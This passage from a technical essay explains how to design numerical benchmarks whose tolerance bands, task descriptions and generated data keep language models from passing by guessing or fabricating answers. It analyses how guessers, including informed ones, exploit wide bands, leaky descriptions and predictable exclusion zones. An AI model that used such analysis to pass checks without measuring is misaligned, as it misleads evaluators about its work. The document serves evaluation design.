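If the probability *p* that a single guess falls inside the tolerance band is 30.5%, the chance that at least one of three independent guesses does is 66%. If *p* is five in a million, three guesses raise the chance to only about 15 in a million. Extra attempts therefore matter mainly where the true value is already too close to the usual guess.

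The designer has to apply this formula to each item and then average the results, which is how *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines success over repeated attempts. Suppose *p* is 60% on half the items and zero on the rest. The average *p* is 30%, and putting that into the formula gives 66% for three attempts. The correct figure is 47%, because more attempts don't help on the items where guesses never pass.

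Attempts may also not be independent, because a model that sees its earlier answers can avoid repeating them. Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, analysed nearly 70 million passwords, assuming that the attacker knows exactly how common each one is. Such an attacker, limited to β guesses per account, tries the β most common passwords, and the success rate is the sum of their probabilities. In a measurement task, each guess covers a band of values, so an informed guesser chooses the *k* bands that together capture the most probability. Their combined probability can't exceed *k* times *p*\*.

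In the evenly spread review test, three well-placed guesses succeed 34% of the time, compared with about 30% for three independent random guesses over the same range. Nine well-placed guesses cover the whole range and always succeed, while nine random ones succeed about 65% of the time. For a guesser with several attempts, this test is roughly a nine-option multiple-choice question. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its comparison of repeated attempts because random guesses over a small answer space inflate the results.

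Feedback makes it easier to pass by guessing. If the grader reveals after each attempt whether the answer was too high or too low, the guesser can start in the middle of the range and halve what remains each time. Four attempts then guarantee a pass, compared with nine without feedback.

### Answers with several fields

Asking for several numbers at once can make guessing much less likely to succeed. If a guess passes each of ten fields with probability 0.3, and the grader requires all ten to be right, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. This multiplication is valid only if passing each field is independent of passing the others. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a related mistake in tests of code generation, that of treating one program's test cases as independent attempts.

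In the extreme case, one field determines another. If a task asks for both the accuracy and the error rate, the second number does not make guessing harder, because the error rate is one minus the accuracy. If the tolerances are equal, a guess that passes the first field also passes the second, so the joint probability stays at 30.5% instead of falling to 9.3%. Adding more fields derived from the same quantity would not lower it either.

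Partial correlation between guesses can also raise the chance that they all pass. Suppose a task asks for a classifier's accuracy on two groups of reviews. Both true values are 0.87, the tolerance is 0.02, and guesses for each group are normal with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.05. Each guess passes 31.1% of the time, so if the two were independent, both would pass 9.7% of the time. But a model that guesses high for one group will probably guess high for the other. If the guesses are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, both pass about 18% of the time, nearly twice as often.

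The Gaussian correlation inequality explains the direction of this error. When guesses are jointly normal and every band is centred on the mean guess, the probability of passing all fields is at least the product of the separate probabilities. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) presents Thomas Royen's proof of the general result. C. G. Khatri and Zbyněk Šidák had each already proved a special case that is enough for tolerance bands. The mean guess is also the worst place for a true value, and there the product makes a test look safer than it is.

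When the bands are off-centre, the product can instead be higher than the joint probability. Suppose the true accuracies on the two groups are 0.85 and 0.90, and the model always gives the same number for both. The separate probabilities are 28.8% and 26.2%, and their product is 7.5%. But the bands, 0.83 to 0.87 and 0.88 to 0.92, don't overlap, so no single number passes both and the joint probability is zero. A designer can use this by choosing true values that break a relationship models expect, for example by making the classifier do better on the group that looks harder.

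The designer should therefore count passing guesses rather than multiply the fields' separate probabilities. This means keeping all the fields of each collected guess together, grading the complete answers, and recording how many pass. The probability that a guess gets every field right can't exceed the probability that it gets the hardest field right, so when every field must be right, one field that is very unlikely to be guessed is enough to protect the answer. Partial credit for each field removes this protection, because the expected score is then the average of the separate probabilities, whether or not the fields are correlated.

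### What the description gives away

The limit *p*\* applies only if the guesser knows nothing about the individual item. The task description, which includes the instructions, file names and any sample rows, must therefore be independent of the true value: the possible values and their probabilities must be the same whichever description the model receives. Otherwise, the guesser can choose a different best guess for each description. If *c* stands for the description, the best success rate becomes

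$$p^*_{\text{desc}} = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_g P(g-d \le T \le g+d \mid c)$$

The maximum is now inside the sum because the guesser reads the description before choosing the guess. Fuller and colleagues define conditional fuzzy min-entropy as −log₂ of this quantity. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general formula that also covers approximate guesses and several tries. It measures how much a system's output helps an attacker guess a secret as the ratio of the success rates with and without the output.

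Suppose the descriptions in the evenly spread review test call a file "hard" when its true value is below 0.575 and "easy" when it is above. Either word halves the range of possible values, which doubles the best success rate from 11.4% to 22.9%. Fuller and colleagues proved that a description with *N* possible versions can multiply the best guess's success rate by at most *N*. One careless word therefore does limited harm, but a number has many possible versions and can reveal the true value. If each description states the share of reversed labels, as in the earlier example of a revealing hint, the best success rate rises to about 99%, the same as if the designer had not spread the values.

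Clues about size help a guesser especially when the tolerance is relative. In the counting task with log-uniform draws, suppose a model can tell from the file size that the count lies between 1,000 and 1,200. Its best guess then passes with probability 0.1001/ln 1.2 ≈ 55%, compared with 1.4% without the clue. If the grader required the exact count, the best guess with the same clue would pass only about half a percent of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) uses exact matching in a counting task and notes that knowing the approximate size earns no credit there.

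Even a description without numbers can help a model guess the true value. In experiments by Park and colleagues, GPT-5's predictions from descriptions alone correlated at 0.62 with actual benchmark scores from 2025. If predictions and scores were jointly normal, that correlation would reduce the spread of uncertainty to √(1 − 0.62²) ≈ 78% of its original width and make a guess about 27% more likely to land in a narrow band. GPT-5 was also well above chance at telling which of two parts of the same benchmark had the higher score, so a worked example that gives one item's true value may help a model estimate the others.

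The conditional formula gives an average, so it can hide a few bad items. If one description in ten reveals the value completely and the others reveal nothing, the overall rate in the review test rises only from 11.4% to about 20%, but a correct answer on the leaking items is no evidence that the model measured anything. The designer should check the success rate for each description as well as the average. Where the task allows it, the simplest safeguard is to use the same text for every item and finish writing it before the generator draws any true values.

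## How wide the tolerance band should be

A tolerance band that is too narrow rejects a model that measured correctly but got a slightly different number from the grader's. A band that is too wide accepts guesses. Let *M* be the answer of a solver who measures correctly, *G* a guess, *t* the true value and *d* the tolerance on either side. The band's discriminating power is the share of measured answers it accepts minus the share of guesses it accepts:

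$$D(d) = P(|M-t| \le d) - P(|G-t| \le d)$$

A tolerance band can be scored by the share of measured answers that pass minus the share of guesses that pass. The score is 1 if every measured answer passes and every guess fails, and 0 if both pass equally often. Widening the band increases both shares, so it helps only as long as the share of measured answers that pass grows more than the share of guesses that pass.

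The formula treats the two errors as equally bad, which may not suit a test for rare fabrication. If a model invents 3 answers in 100 and the grader rejects 5% of the honest ones, the grader wrongly fails about five honest answers, which is more than the total number of invented ones.

False rejections also add up when a task requires several numbers. If each of ten fields accepts 95% of honest answers and the errors are independent, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of honest solvers pass all ten. For 99% to pass, each field would have to accept about 99.9% of honest answers.

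### Why correct measurements differ

Honest variation is the spread of answers among solvers who all measure correctly. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to rerun the code behind published papers and report numbers from the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of stronger agents on the hardest version and found grading errors in 7 of that version's 45 tasks. The accepted ranges had not allowed for floating-point differences, rounding or a second legitimate answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these errors.

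Honest solvers who draw their own data get different results because their samples differ. Random initialisation has a similar effect when a task involves training a model, because two runs that start from different random weights end with slightly different accuracies.

Rounding can matter even when every solver runs the same code on the same data. In one CORE-Bench task, an accuracy appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. An agent that reported the unrounded number failed because the grader's value came from the figure. Software versions can also change a result. In another task, a classifier's true positive rate differs between Python 3.12 with newer libraries and the Python 3.6 of the original runs.

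Some questions have more than one legitimate answer. The output of one paper's code contains three p-values that fit the same question, and the updated grader accepts any of them. This is better than a band wide enough to cover all three, which would also accept every number in between.

Fixing the seed makes answers agree only if every solver runs the same random steps in the same order after setting it. One task asks for a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. The script sets its seed at the beginning, so running the whole script always gives the same p-value. An agent that reruns only the bootstrap gets different random samples and may get a different p-value.

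### How much sampling contributes

Suppose the review task supplies the script that generates reviews instead of a finished file, and each solver must generate 400 reviews and score the classifier on them. The classifier is right 63% of the time in the long run, and the grader uses 0.63 as the true value. The standard error of an honest answer, meaning its typical distance from 0.63, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

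A tolerance of 0.02 is 0.83 standard errors, so under a normal approximation the band rejects about 41% of honest answers. With 10,000 reviews per solver, the standard error falls to 0.0048 and the same band rejects about 3 honest answers in 100,000. About 2,240 reviews per solver would be enough to lower the false-rejection rate to 5%.

The problem gets worse if the designer also estimates the true value from a sample. With a separate set of 400 reviews, the difference between the designer's estimate and an honest solver's has a standard error of 0.024 × √2 ≈ 0.034, and the band rejects about 56% of honest answers on average. A designer who can't calculate the true value exactly should estimate it from far more data than any solver will use.

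### Estimating honest variation from repeated runs

For most other sources of variation there is no simple formula, so the designer has to run a reference solution several times and see how much the results differ. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of one further run. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

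$$m \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The factor *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean and the variation of the new run.

Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so *t* is 4.30 and the interval extends about 5*s* on either side of the mean. If three solvers with 400 reviews each get 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66, the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.76. If they get 0.63, 0.63 and 0.64, it runs from about 0.605 to 0.662 and rejects roughly 24% of later honest answers. Both sets of results could easily come from the same process. The 95% is an average over many such intervals, and any one of them can accept far more or far fewer honest answers. The multiplier on *s* drops from 5 to about 2.4 with ten runs and about 2.1 with thirty.

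Three runs can also miss variation. For one question, Nadgir and colleagues got the same answer from three runs, but several agents failed the question without making a visible mistake. Two more runs showed that the answer was not deterministic. If code gives one answer in 80% of runs and another in 20%, three runs will all agree about half the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the less common answer.

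Repeating one script on one machine measures only the variation within that setup. To see how software versions and methods affect the result, the designer needs to run the reference solution in different environments and preferably collect solutions from people who have seen only the task text. If their answers cluster around different values, the instructions are probably ambiguous, and a wider band would hide the ambiguity.

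### Reducing the variation instead of widening the band

If the band rejects too many honest answers, a designer can widen it or make honest answers agree more closely. The table below compares these options for a review test whose true values are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.75. The guesser knows this range and always gives the best fixed answer. The calculations use the standard error at 0.63, since the standard error changes little across the range.

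| What each solver scores | Tolerance | Honest answers rejected | Guesses accepted | Discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 reviews of their own | 0.02 | 41% | 11% | 0.48 |
| 400 reviews of their own | 0.045 | 6% | 26% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 reviews of their own | 0.02 | under 0.1% | 11% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 reviews of their own | 0.0125 | 1% | 7% | 0.92 |
| The same file of 2,000 reviews | 0.006 | 0% | 3% | 0.97 |

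With 400 reviews per solver, a tolerance of about 0.045 gives the highest discriminating power but still accepts a quarter of guesses. More reviews allow a narrower band. Giving every solver the same file works best, because answers then vary only through rounding to two decimals, provided the instructions also specify how to treat malformed rows.

Widening the band does less harm if the guesser doesn't know how the true values arise, but giving everyone the same rows also protects against guessers who do.

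If the instructions prescribe every step, the test no longer measures whether a model can choose a sound method. This loss is usually acceptable when the test only checks whether the model took the measurement at all. If the test should also measure the choice of method, the designer can specify the data and the quantity precisely and use independent reference solutions to set the band.

### Tolerance rules in current use

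CORE-Bench 1.1 still uses the 95% prediction interval but corrects the errors that Nadgir and colleagues found. It extends each end of the interval by the default margin of NumPy's `isclose` function, which is 10⁻⁸ plus a hundred-thousandth of the value. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the stored true value is rounded, and lists more than one accepted answer for a few questions.

These corrections matter because only 17 of the benchmark's original 181 questions had answers that varied at random. For the rest, three identical runs give an interval of zero width, which leaves no room for rounding. Siegel and colleagues deliberately chose papers whose results varied little between runs. This keeps the bands narrow, but it also leaves out research whose results are hard to reproduce exactly.

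*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relied on expert judgement instead. Agents try to reproduce results from 20 astrophysics papers, and the papers' authors supplied a tolerance to allow for sampling and numerical differences between correct implementations. An author is likely to know which steps are sensitive, but can still misjudge how closely an independent implementation should agree. Checking the tolerance against a few independent solutions would reveal such an error.

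A task in ReplicationBench passes only if all its values are right. One task requires the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, each given as a median and the two ends of a 90% interval, which makes nine numbers. If each tolerance accepted 95% of honest answers and the errors were independent, 37% of honest solvers would fail. The real failure rate would probably be lower, because an error in the underlying samples tends to shift several of the nine numbers together.

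Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, combined three limits in a benchmark of 403 Earth-science tasks. For a true value *y*, the tolerance is

$$\lambda = \max(\tau_{\text{abs}},\ \tau_{\text{rel}}|y|,\ f)$$

where τ_abs is an absolute tolerance, τ_rel a relative one, and *f* a floor chosen for the particular field. Because the largest term applies, adding a limit can only widen the band. If the designer of the review task set an absolute tolerance of 0.02 and then added a relative tolerance of 5%, the relative one would take over for every true value above 0.40. At 0.63, the tolerance would grow to 0.0315. The floor and the absolute tolerance both set a minimum width, so only the larger of them has any effect on a given field.

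Human annotators checked that TerraBench's numerical outputs were scientifically reasonable and neither too strict nor too permissive. The answer format also requires tolerances next to each value. A designer who copies this format should make sure the grader takes tolerances from its own records and not from the model's answer. The task text also shouldn't state an absolute tolerance calculated from a known percentage, because a model told that 0.0315 is 5% of the true value can work out that the value is 0.63.

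TerraBench reports a strict score and a partial-credit score, which halves an answer's credit for each tolerance width of error beyond the band. Partial credit raises the score a model can get by guessing. In the evenly spread review test with a tolerance of 0.02, always answering 0.575 passes 11% of items under strict grading but gets 28% of the credit under partial grading. An answer of 0.87 to an item with a true value of 0.63 would still get almost no credit.

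*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) accepted errors of up to 15% on 206 numerical questions about nuclear engineering, to allow for rounding and slightly different physical constants. One question asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing a kilogram of uranium-235. The expected answer is 200 kilograms, so anything from 170 to 230 passes. The researchers acknowledge that the tolerance may affect the scores, especially on questions that need high precision.

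A margin like this may suit textbook calculations, where using different constants can shift a correct answer. It would be far too wide for the review task. If the true value is 0.88, it accepts every accuracy from 0.748 to 1, which includes about 99% of the guesses centred on 0.87. The two tasks need different percentages because honest answers vary by different amounts in each.

### The 5% rule in chart reading

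Many chart-reading benchmarks use a tolerance that was meant to allow for the errors of earlier software. *ChartQA* (2022) followed an older benchmark, PlotQA, in accepting numerical answers within 5% of the true value, to allow for small inaccuracies that automatic data extraction from a chart image may introduce. The rule makes sense for estimating the height of an unlabelled bar, but it applied to every numerical answer, even years, so if the correct answer was 2010, anything from 1910 to 2110 was accepted.

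Later benchmarks changed this. *ChartQAPro* made an exception for answers that are years, and *EvoChart* labels each question as strict or flexible. Strict questions ask for values printed on the chart and allow no error, while flexible ones ask for values that the reader has to estimate and allow 5%. This matches the tolerance to how much honest answers vary, because everyone who reads a printed number correctly gets the same answer.

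Researchers still use the old margin for other numbers. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding*, from September 2026, applies it to numerical questions from three benchmarks.

*ChartAgent* reports how much the choice of tolerance affects scores. It compares a system of the same name, which reads charts using image-analysis tools, with ten other models on ChartBench, where about three quarters of the charts have no printed values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eleven systems.

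| System | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
| Phi-3 Vision | 35.4 | 38.6 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.4 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| DePlot | 26.0 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 43.2 |

ChartAgent comes first at every tolerance, but its lead over GPT-4o is only one point at 0.1% and almost 18 points at 1%. A tolerance of 0.1% is probably too narrow for bars without printed values, since even a careful reading of the axis will usually be off by more than that. The narrow tolerance therefore hides most of ChartAgent's advantage in estimating such values.

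The 5% column should be read with caution because its scores probably come from a different set of answers or questions than the other columns. DePlot's score falls when the tolerance rises from 5% to 10%, which is impossible if the grader is scoring the same answers to the same questions. Phi-3 Vision gains 11 points between 3% and 5% but less than one point between 5% and 10%.

A table like this can help a designer choose a tolerance. ChartAgent gains almost 20 points between 0.1% and 1% but only 3 between 10% and 15%, so most of its correct readings are probably close to the true value. Answers that pass only at 15% could be poor readings or guesses. To separate them, the designer also needs the same table for a model that has not seen the charts.

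### Values at or near zero

A purely relative tolerance fails when the true value is zero. Yuchi and colleagues' published grading code divides the error by the true value. If that is zero, Python raises an error, the code skips the item, and even a correct answer of 0 counts as wrong. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* avoids the division by zero by replacing any divisor smaller than 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. An answer of exactly 0 then passes, but an answer of 0.000001 still fails, although for most purposes it is the same as 0.

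An absolute tolerance or a floor solves this, but it can easily be too large for small values. One ReplicationBench task has a true value of 0.000011, the median error of a method for calculating gravitational forces. A tolerance of 0.001 would accept 0 and also an answer 90 times too large. The designer should set the tolerance from repeated runs of the same measurement. If only the order of magnitude is stable between correct solutions, the grader can compare logarithms, which means accepting answers within a certain factor of the true value, but this works only for positive values.

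### Values near a limit

Accuracies and other proportions can't go below 0 or above 1, and sampling variation shrinks near these limits. With 400 reviews, the standard error is 0.024 at an accuracy of 0.63 but only 0.005 at 0.99. A single tolerance for the whole range will be too narrow in the middle or too wide at the ends. At 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 also accepts a perfect score of 1, which a model might well guess without measuring.

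Another problem with a relative tolerance is that its strictness depends on how the designer phrases the question. If a classifier's accuracy is 0.98, a 5% rule accepts any answer from 0.931 up, which corresponds to error rates from 0 to 6.9%. If the task asked for the error rate instead, the true value would be 2% and the same rule would accept only 1.9% to 2.1%. An absolute tolerance accepts the same range of error rates under either phrasing.

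### Counts and required digits

For small counts, a relative tolerance takes effect suddenly. A 5% rule requires an exact answer for any count up to 19, because 5% of 19 is less than one. At 20, it accepts 19, 20 and 21. If correct solvers always agree on a count, the grader can require an exact match at every size.

Exact matching doesn't prevent lucky guesses when a count has few possible values. If the true count is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Larger counts are harder to guess, provided the tolerance doesn't grow with them. In one ReplicationBench task, the model has to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. A 5% tolerance would accept more than 86,000 counts. Correct solutions might differ by a few stars at a cut-off, so allowing a difference of ten stars would be more sensible.

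The designer can also reduce variation by specifying the number of digits. Asking for four decimals instead of two cuts the largest rounding error from 0.005 to 0.00005, so the tolerance can be much narrower. Models can invent precise-looking numbers, so the extra digits alone are not evidence of a measurement.

The grader shouldn't round a submitted answer to match a coarsely rounded true value. If it stores 0.63 as 0.6 and rounds every answer to one decimal place, it will accept anything from about 0.55 to 0.65. Storing the unrounded value and stating the required precision in the task avoids this.

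In the review task, the designer could avoid rounding by asking for the number of correctly classified reviews. If true values are spread evenly between 800 and 1,500 out of 2,000, a guess has a 1 in 701 chance of matching exactly. Differences in hardware or number formats could still change the classifier's output on a few borderline reviews. If repeated runs on different machines never differ by more than five reviews, the grader can accept counts within five of the true one. The best guess would then pass 1.6% of the time.

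## Generating data whose true values lie away from the guesses

After learning what models guess and how much correct answers vary, a designer needs to produce data whose true values lie away from those guesses. A program can do this by generating a file, measuring it, and starting again if the result is too easy to guess.

### The procedure

The designer first finishes the task text and sets an exclusion zone, the range of likely guesses in which no true value may fall. For each item, the generator then follows these steps:

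1. Draw a parameter that controls the answer, such as the share of labels to reverse, from a wide range and independently of the task text.
2. Generate the data from a new seed, and record the seed and the software versions.
3. Read the finished file back and compute the true value from it, as a correct solver would.
4. Compute the tolerance band, and also the answers that plausible wrong methods would give.
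5. If the band touches the exclusion zone or contains a wrong method's answer, discard everything and return to step 1.
6. Otherwise, store the true value and the band where the tested model cannot read them.

Suppose again that guesses in the review task follow a normal distribution with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.05. An exclusion zone from 0.77 to 0.97 covers about 95% of them. With a tolerance of 0.02, a true value must be below 0.75 or above 0.99 so that its tolerance band doesn't overlap the zone. The riskiest permitted values are just under 0.75, where about 2% of guesses would still pass.

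Real guesses cluster at certain values, so the zone may need several parts. If many models answer exactly 0.50, the designer can add that point to the zone, which rules out true values from 0.48 to 0.52. The designer can find all the parts at once by rejecting any true value whose band would accept more than, say, 2% of the collected guesses.

Generators commonly discard a bad draw and draw again. *ARC-GEN* (2025), which produces grid puzzles, checks constraints, such as that boxes don't overlap, and tries other parameter values if one is violated. Moving a forbidden value to the nearest permitted one instead creates a new spike at that value. For example, if draws are uniform between 0.20 and 0.98, 29% lie above 0.75. Moving these down to 0.75 would let a model that always answers 0.73 pass about 35% of items.

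The generator also has to draw a new parameter each time it regenerates the data. If it kept a parameter chosen to give a true value near 0.76 and regenerated only the data, it would eventually produce a file whose true value is slightly below 0.75, and such values would pile up at the edge of the zone.

### Why the check uses the finished data

The parameter sets what the generator aims at, and the finished file usually misses the target slightly. Suppose the generator aims at an accuracy of 0.74 with 2,000 reviews. The accuracy of the finished file then has a standard deviation of

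$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{2000}} \approx 0.010$$

and on about 15% of files it exceeds 0.75. A check on the parameter would let all of these through, although their bands reach into the exclusion zone.

Grading against the parameter would be worse. On about 4% of files, the accuracy in the finished file differs from 0.74 by more than the tolerance of 0.02, so every solver who measured it correctly would fail. Besides sampling, the difference may arise because the script removes duplicates after drawing the labels, rounds values when it writes the file, or contains a bug. Computing the true value from the file the model will receive accounts for all of these, provided the computation is right.

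### Reaching a target accuracy

Reversing some of the labels is the easiest way to change a classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is normally right on a share *a*₀ of reviews and the generator reverses a random share *r* of the labels, the expected accuracy is

$$a = a_0(1-r) + (1-a_0)\,r$$

Solving for *r* gives

$$r = \frac{a_0 - a}{2a_0 - 1}$$

To lower the accuracy from 0.88 to 0.63, the generator has to reverse about 33% of the labels, or 658 out of 2,000. Some of these reversals turn errors into matches, so the number of matches falls by only 500.

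The generator can also run the classifier first and reverse labels only where the classifier was right. Each reversal then lowers the number of matches by exactly one, so 500 reversals lower it from 1,760 to 1,260. The generator can raise the accuracy above 0.88 by reversing labels where the classifier was wrong.

Both methods leave false labels in the file. Mixing easy and hard reviews avoids this. If the classifier is right on 95% of plain reviews and 30% of sarcastic ones, its expected accuracy on a file with 51% plain reviews is about 0.63, and every label is correct. The mixture can only reach accuracies between 0.30 and 0.95, but that is enough for most purposes.

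### Reaching a target mean

Suppose a file holds 5,000 humidity readings from a warehouse and the task is to report their mean to one decimal place, with a tolerance of 0.1. Most collected guesses lie between 40% and 55%, so the designer sets an exclusion zone from 35% to 60%.

Drawing the readings from a mixture of distributions hides the mean better than drawing them all from a single bell curve around an unusual value. The single curve would work, but a model could estimate its mean from the first few rows. In a mixture, readings might centre on 38% while the loading doors are shut and on 81% while they are open. If *w* is the share of readings taken with the doors open, the expected mean is 38(1 − *w*) + 81*w*, and a target of 62.3% requires *w* ≈ 0.565. By changing *w* or moving the two centres, the generator can produce a wide range of means. A model that looks only at a stretch of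 rows with the doors shut will answer about 38%.

Computing the true value from the finished file matters even more in this example. If the generator decides at random for each row whether the doors are open, and readings vary by about 5 points within each state, the mean of the finished file has a standard error of about 0.31, three times the tolerance. A grader that stored 62.3 as the true value would reject every correct answer on about three files in four.

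### Reaching a target count

For a row count, the likely guesses are round numbers, such as 1,000, and any number in the task text. The designer should draw the count with a random number generator, because an irregular-looking number chosen by a model may be one that the model picks often.

Ansari measured how much probability would have to move to make every number equally likely. The amount was below 1% for two software random generators, and between 26% and 97% for 15 instruction-tuned language models choosing a number from 1 to 30. A tenth of the counts from a random generator will be multiples of 10, and the designer should keep these unless they are in the exclusion zone.

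The generator should draw the count first and then build the file to match. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) had less freedom with *CLEVR*, a dataset of automatically generated questions about pictures of simple shapes. They discarded questions to make the answers within each family of questions roughly equally common. This worked for questions about colour, where a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer was right about one time in eight, as expected with eight colours.

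Counts were harder to even out. Each picture contained only three to ten objects, and a question such as how many cubes are red concerned only some of them. Always giving the most frequent answer to counting questions was right 35% of the time. A neural network given the question but not the picture reached 42%, so the answer was partly predictable from the wording. The designer of a measurement task can make every value in the range equally likely by choosing the count first.

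### Answers from plausible wrong methods

A model may examine the data and still use the wrong method. If that method's answer falls within the tolerance band, the grader will mark it correct. The generator should therefore run the common wrong methods on each item and reject the item if any of their answers falls within the band.

In the humidity task, suppose the sensor recorded a 0 whenever it failed, and the instructions ask for the mean of valid readings only. If a share *q* of all rows have the invalid value *v* and the true mean is *m*, a model that forgets to remove them gets

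$$m + q(v - m)$$

To fail a model that never cleans the data, the generator must make *q*|*v* − *m*| exceed the tolerance. With a true mean of 62.1 from 5,000 valid readings, eight failed readings shift the result by just under 0.1, so the model would pass. With 100 failed readings, its answer is 60.9, which is clearly wrong. The median of the valid readings is about 75, so a model that confuses the median with the mean also fails.

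A model asked for an accuracy *a* might mix up the codes for positive and negative and report 1 − *a* instead. The two values are within 0.02 of each other when *a* is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the generator should reject accuracies in that range. A model asked for a row count might include the header, which changes the answer by only one. The grader then has to require the exact count, or the generator has to add more header and comment lines than the tolerance allows. A file with 3,187 valid records, 46 duplicates, 112 malformed lines and a header has 3,346 lines, so a model that counts lines gives an answer that is 159 too high.

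*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. Experts wrote 260 functions that damage clean tables by inserting missing values, placeholders such as 9999, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between columns. Each function changes at most 10% of the rows and produces a damaged table and a repaired one. The model receives the damaged table, and the benchmark computes the true value from the repaired one. The experts wrote the functions so that applying the right formula to the damaged table gives a wrong answer or none.

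Testing on damaged tables revealed errors that testing on clean ones could not. With a Python tool, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but its accuracy fell to 83.3% on tables with outliers and 41.1% on tables with contradictions between columns. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% on clean tables to 30.4% on those with contradictions. The models made these errors even though the instructions warned them about all five kinds of damage. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may clean data better.

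Gu and colleagues also noticed that models with code often applied a standard routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. o4-mini succeeded on 67.6% of tables when dropping rows was the correct repair, but on only 44.8% when it had to recover a value from other cells. The list of wrong methods should therefore include dropping incomplete rows whenever the missing values can be recovered.

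A logic puzzle allows a stricter version of this check. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generates puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. For every clue, it proves that the puzzle would have a second solution without that clue, so a solver who overlooks one cannot be certain of the answer. A numerical task rarely allows such a proof, because nobody can list every wrong method, but the designer can find more of them by looking at the wrong answers in trial runs.

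### Can a model learn to avoid the zone too?

The main objection to an exclusion zone is that it is predictable. The zone makes naive guesses fail, but a model with information about how the generator draws its values can improve its guesses by ruling out the values inside the zone.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the true accuracies are spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.98. Any fixed guess at least 0.02 from either end passes on 0.04/0.78 ≈ 5.1% of items. The naive guesser, whose answers centre on 0.87, passes on about 5.0%. Removing all true values above 0.75 cuts the naive guesser's pass rate to about 0.07% but raises the informed guesser's to 0.04/0.55 ≈ 7.3%, because the remaining range is narrower.

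The designer can calculate in advance the most an exclusion zone could help the informed guesser. If the generator keeps a share *k* of its draws, the best guess can become at most 1/*k* times as successful. In this example *k* is 0.55/0.78 ≈ 0.71, and 5.1%/0.71 gives the 7.3%. An exclusion zone that discards nine draws in ten could make the best guess ten times as successful.

This effect is small compared with that of changing only the seed, which lets the informed guesser pass on over 99% of files. But 7.3% may still be too high for a test that has to detect rare fabrication, and there are several ways to reduce it.

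Narrowing the tolerance is usually better than widening the range. Extending the range down to 0.05 lowers the informed guesser's success to 5.7% but produces some very strange classifiers. If every solver receives the same file, a tolerance of 0.006 is enough to allow for rounding, and the best guess then succeeds on 2.2% of items.

The designer can still let some true values fall in the typical range of 0.75 to 0.98. The table shows the effect with the original tolerance of 0.02.

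| Share of true values above 0.75 | Naive guesser passes | Informed guesser passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 29% (no exclusion zone) | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Keeping typical values in 10% of the items helps the naive guesser more than it hurts the informed one, since it raises the naive guesser's success rate by 1.7 percentage points and lowers the informed guesser's by only 0.7. But it also prevents a model from ruling out the usual answer. The naive guesser succeeds on about 17% of the typical items, so results for those items should be reported separately. Excluding them from the score would return the informed guesser's success rate to 7.3% on the remaining items.

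*GQA* (2019), a dataset of questions about photographs, is a precedent for keeping typical answers. It discarded some questions with common answers, which made the answers less predictable, but kept the answers in the same order of frequency. The most common answer therefore remained the best guess, although it was correct less often.

Changing the range of allowed true values between versions of a test can catch a model that has learned an old version. If the first version allows values from 0.20 to 0.75 and the second only from 0.20 to 0.55, a model that has learned to answer 0.65 fails every item in the second. But an answer of 0.40, which is possible in both, passes on 7.3% of items in the first version and 11.4% in the second, so the change makes guessing easier for a model that knows both ranges. Varying the range helps only if the versions don't all allow the same narrow set of values.

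The designer can keep the generator's code and the exclusion zone private. This probably works for a while, but people can soon infer the zone from published answers. If true values were spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.98, the chance of ten in a row falling below 0.75 would be only 3%. Anyone who sees ten such answers has good reason to suspect that the designer is avoiding high values.

The most reliable of these measures is a narrow band, because it limits both guessers and doesn't depend on what they know.

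### Where two existing generators place their answers

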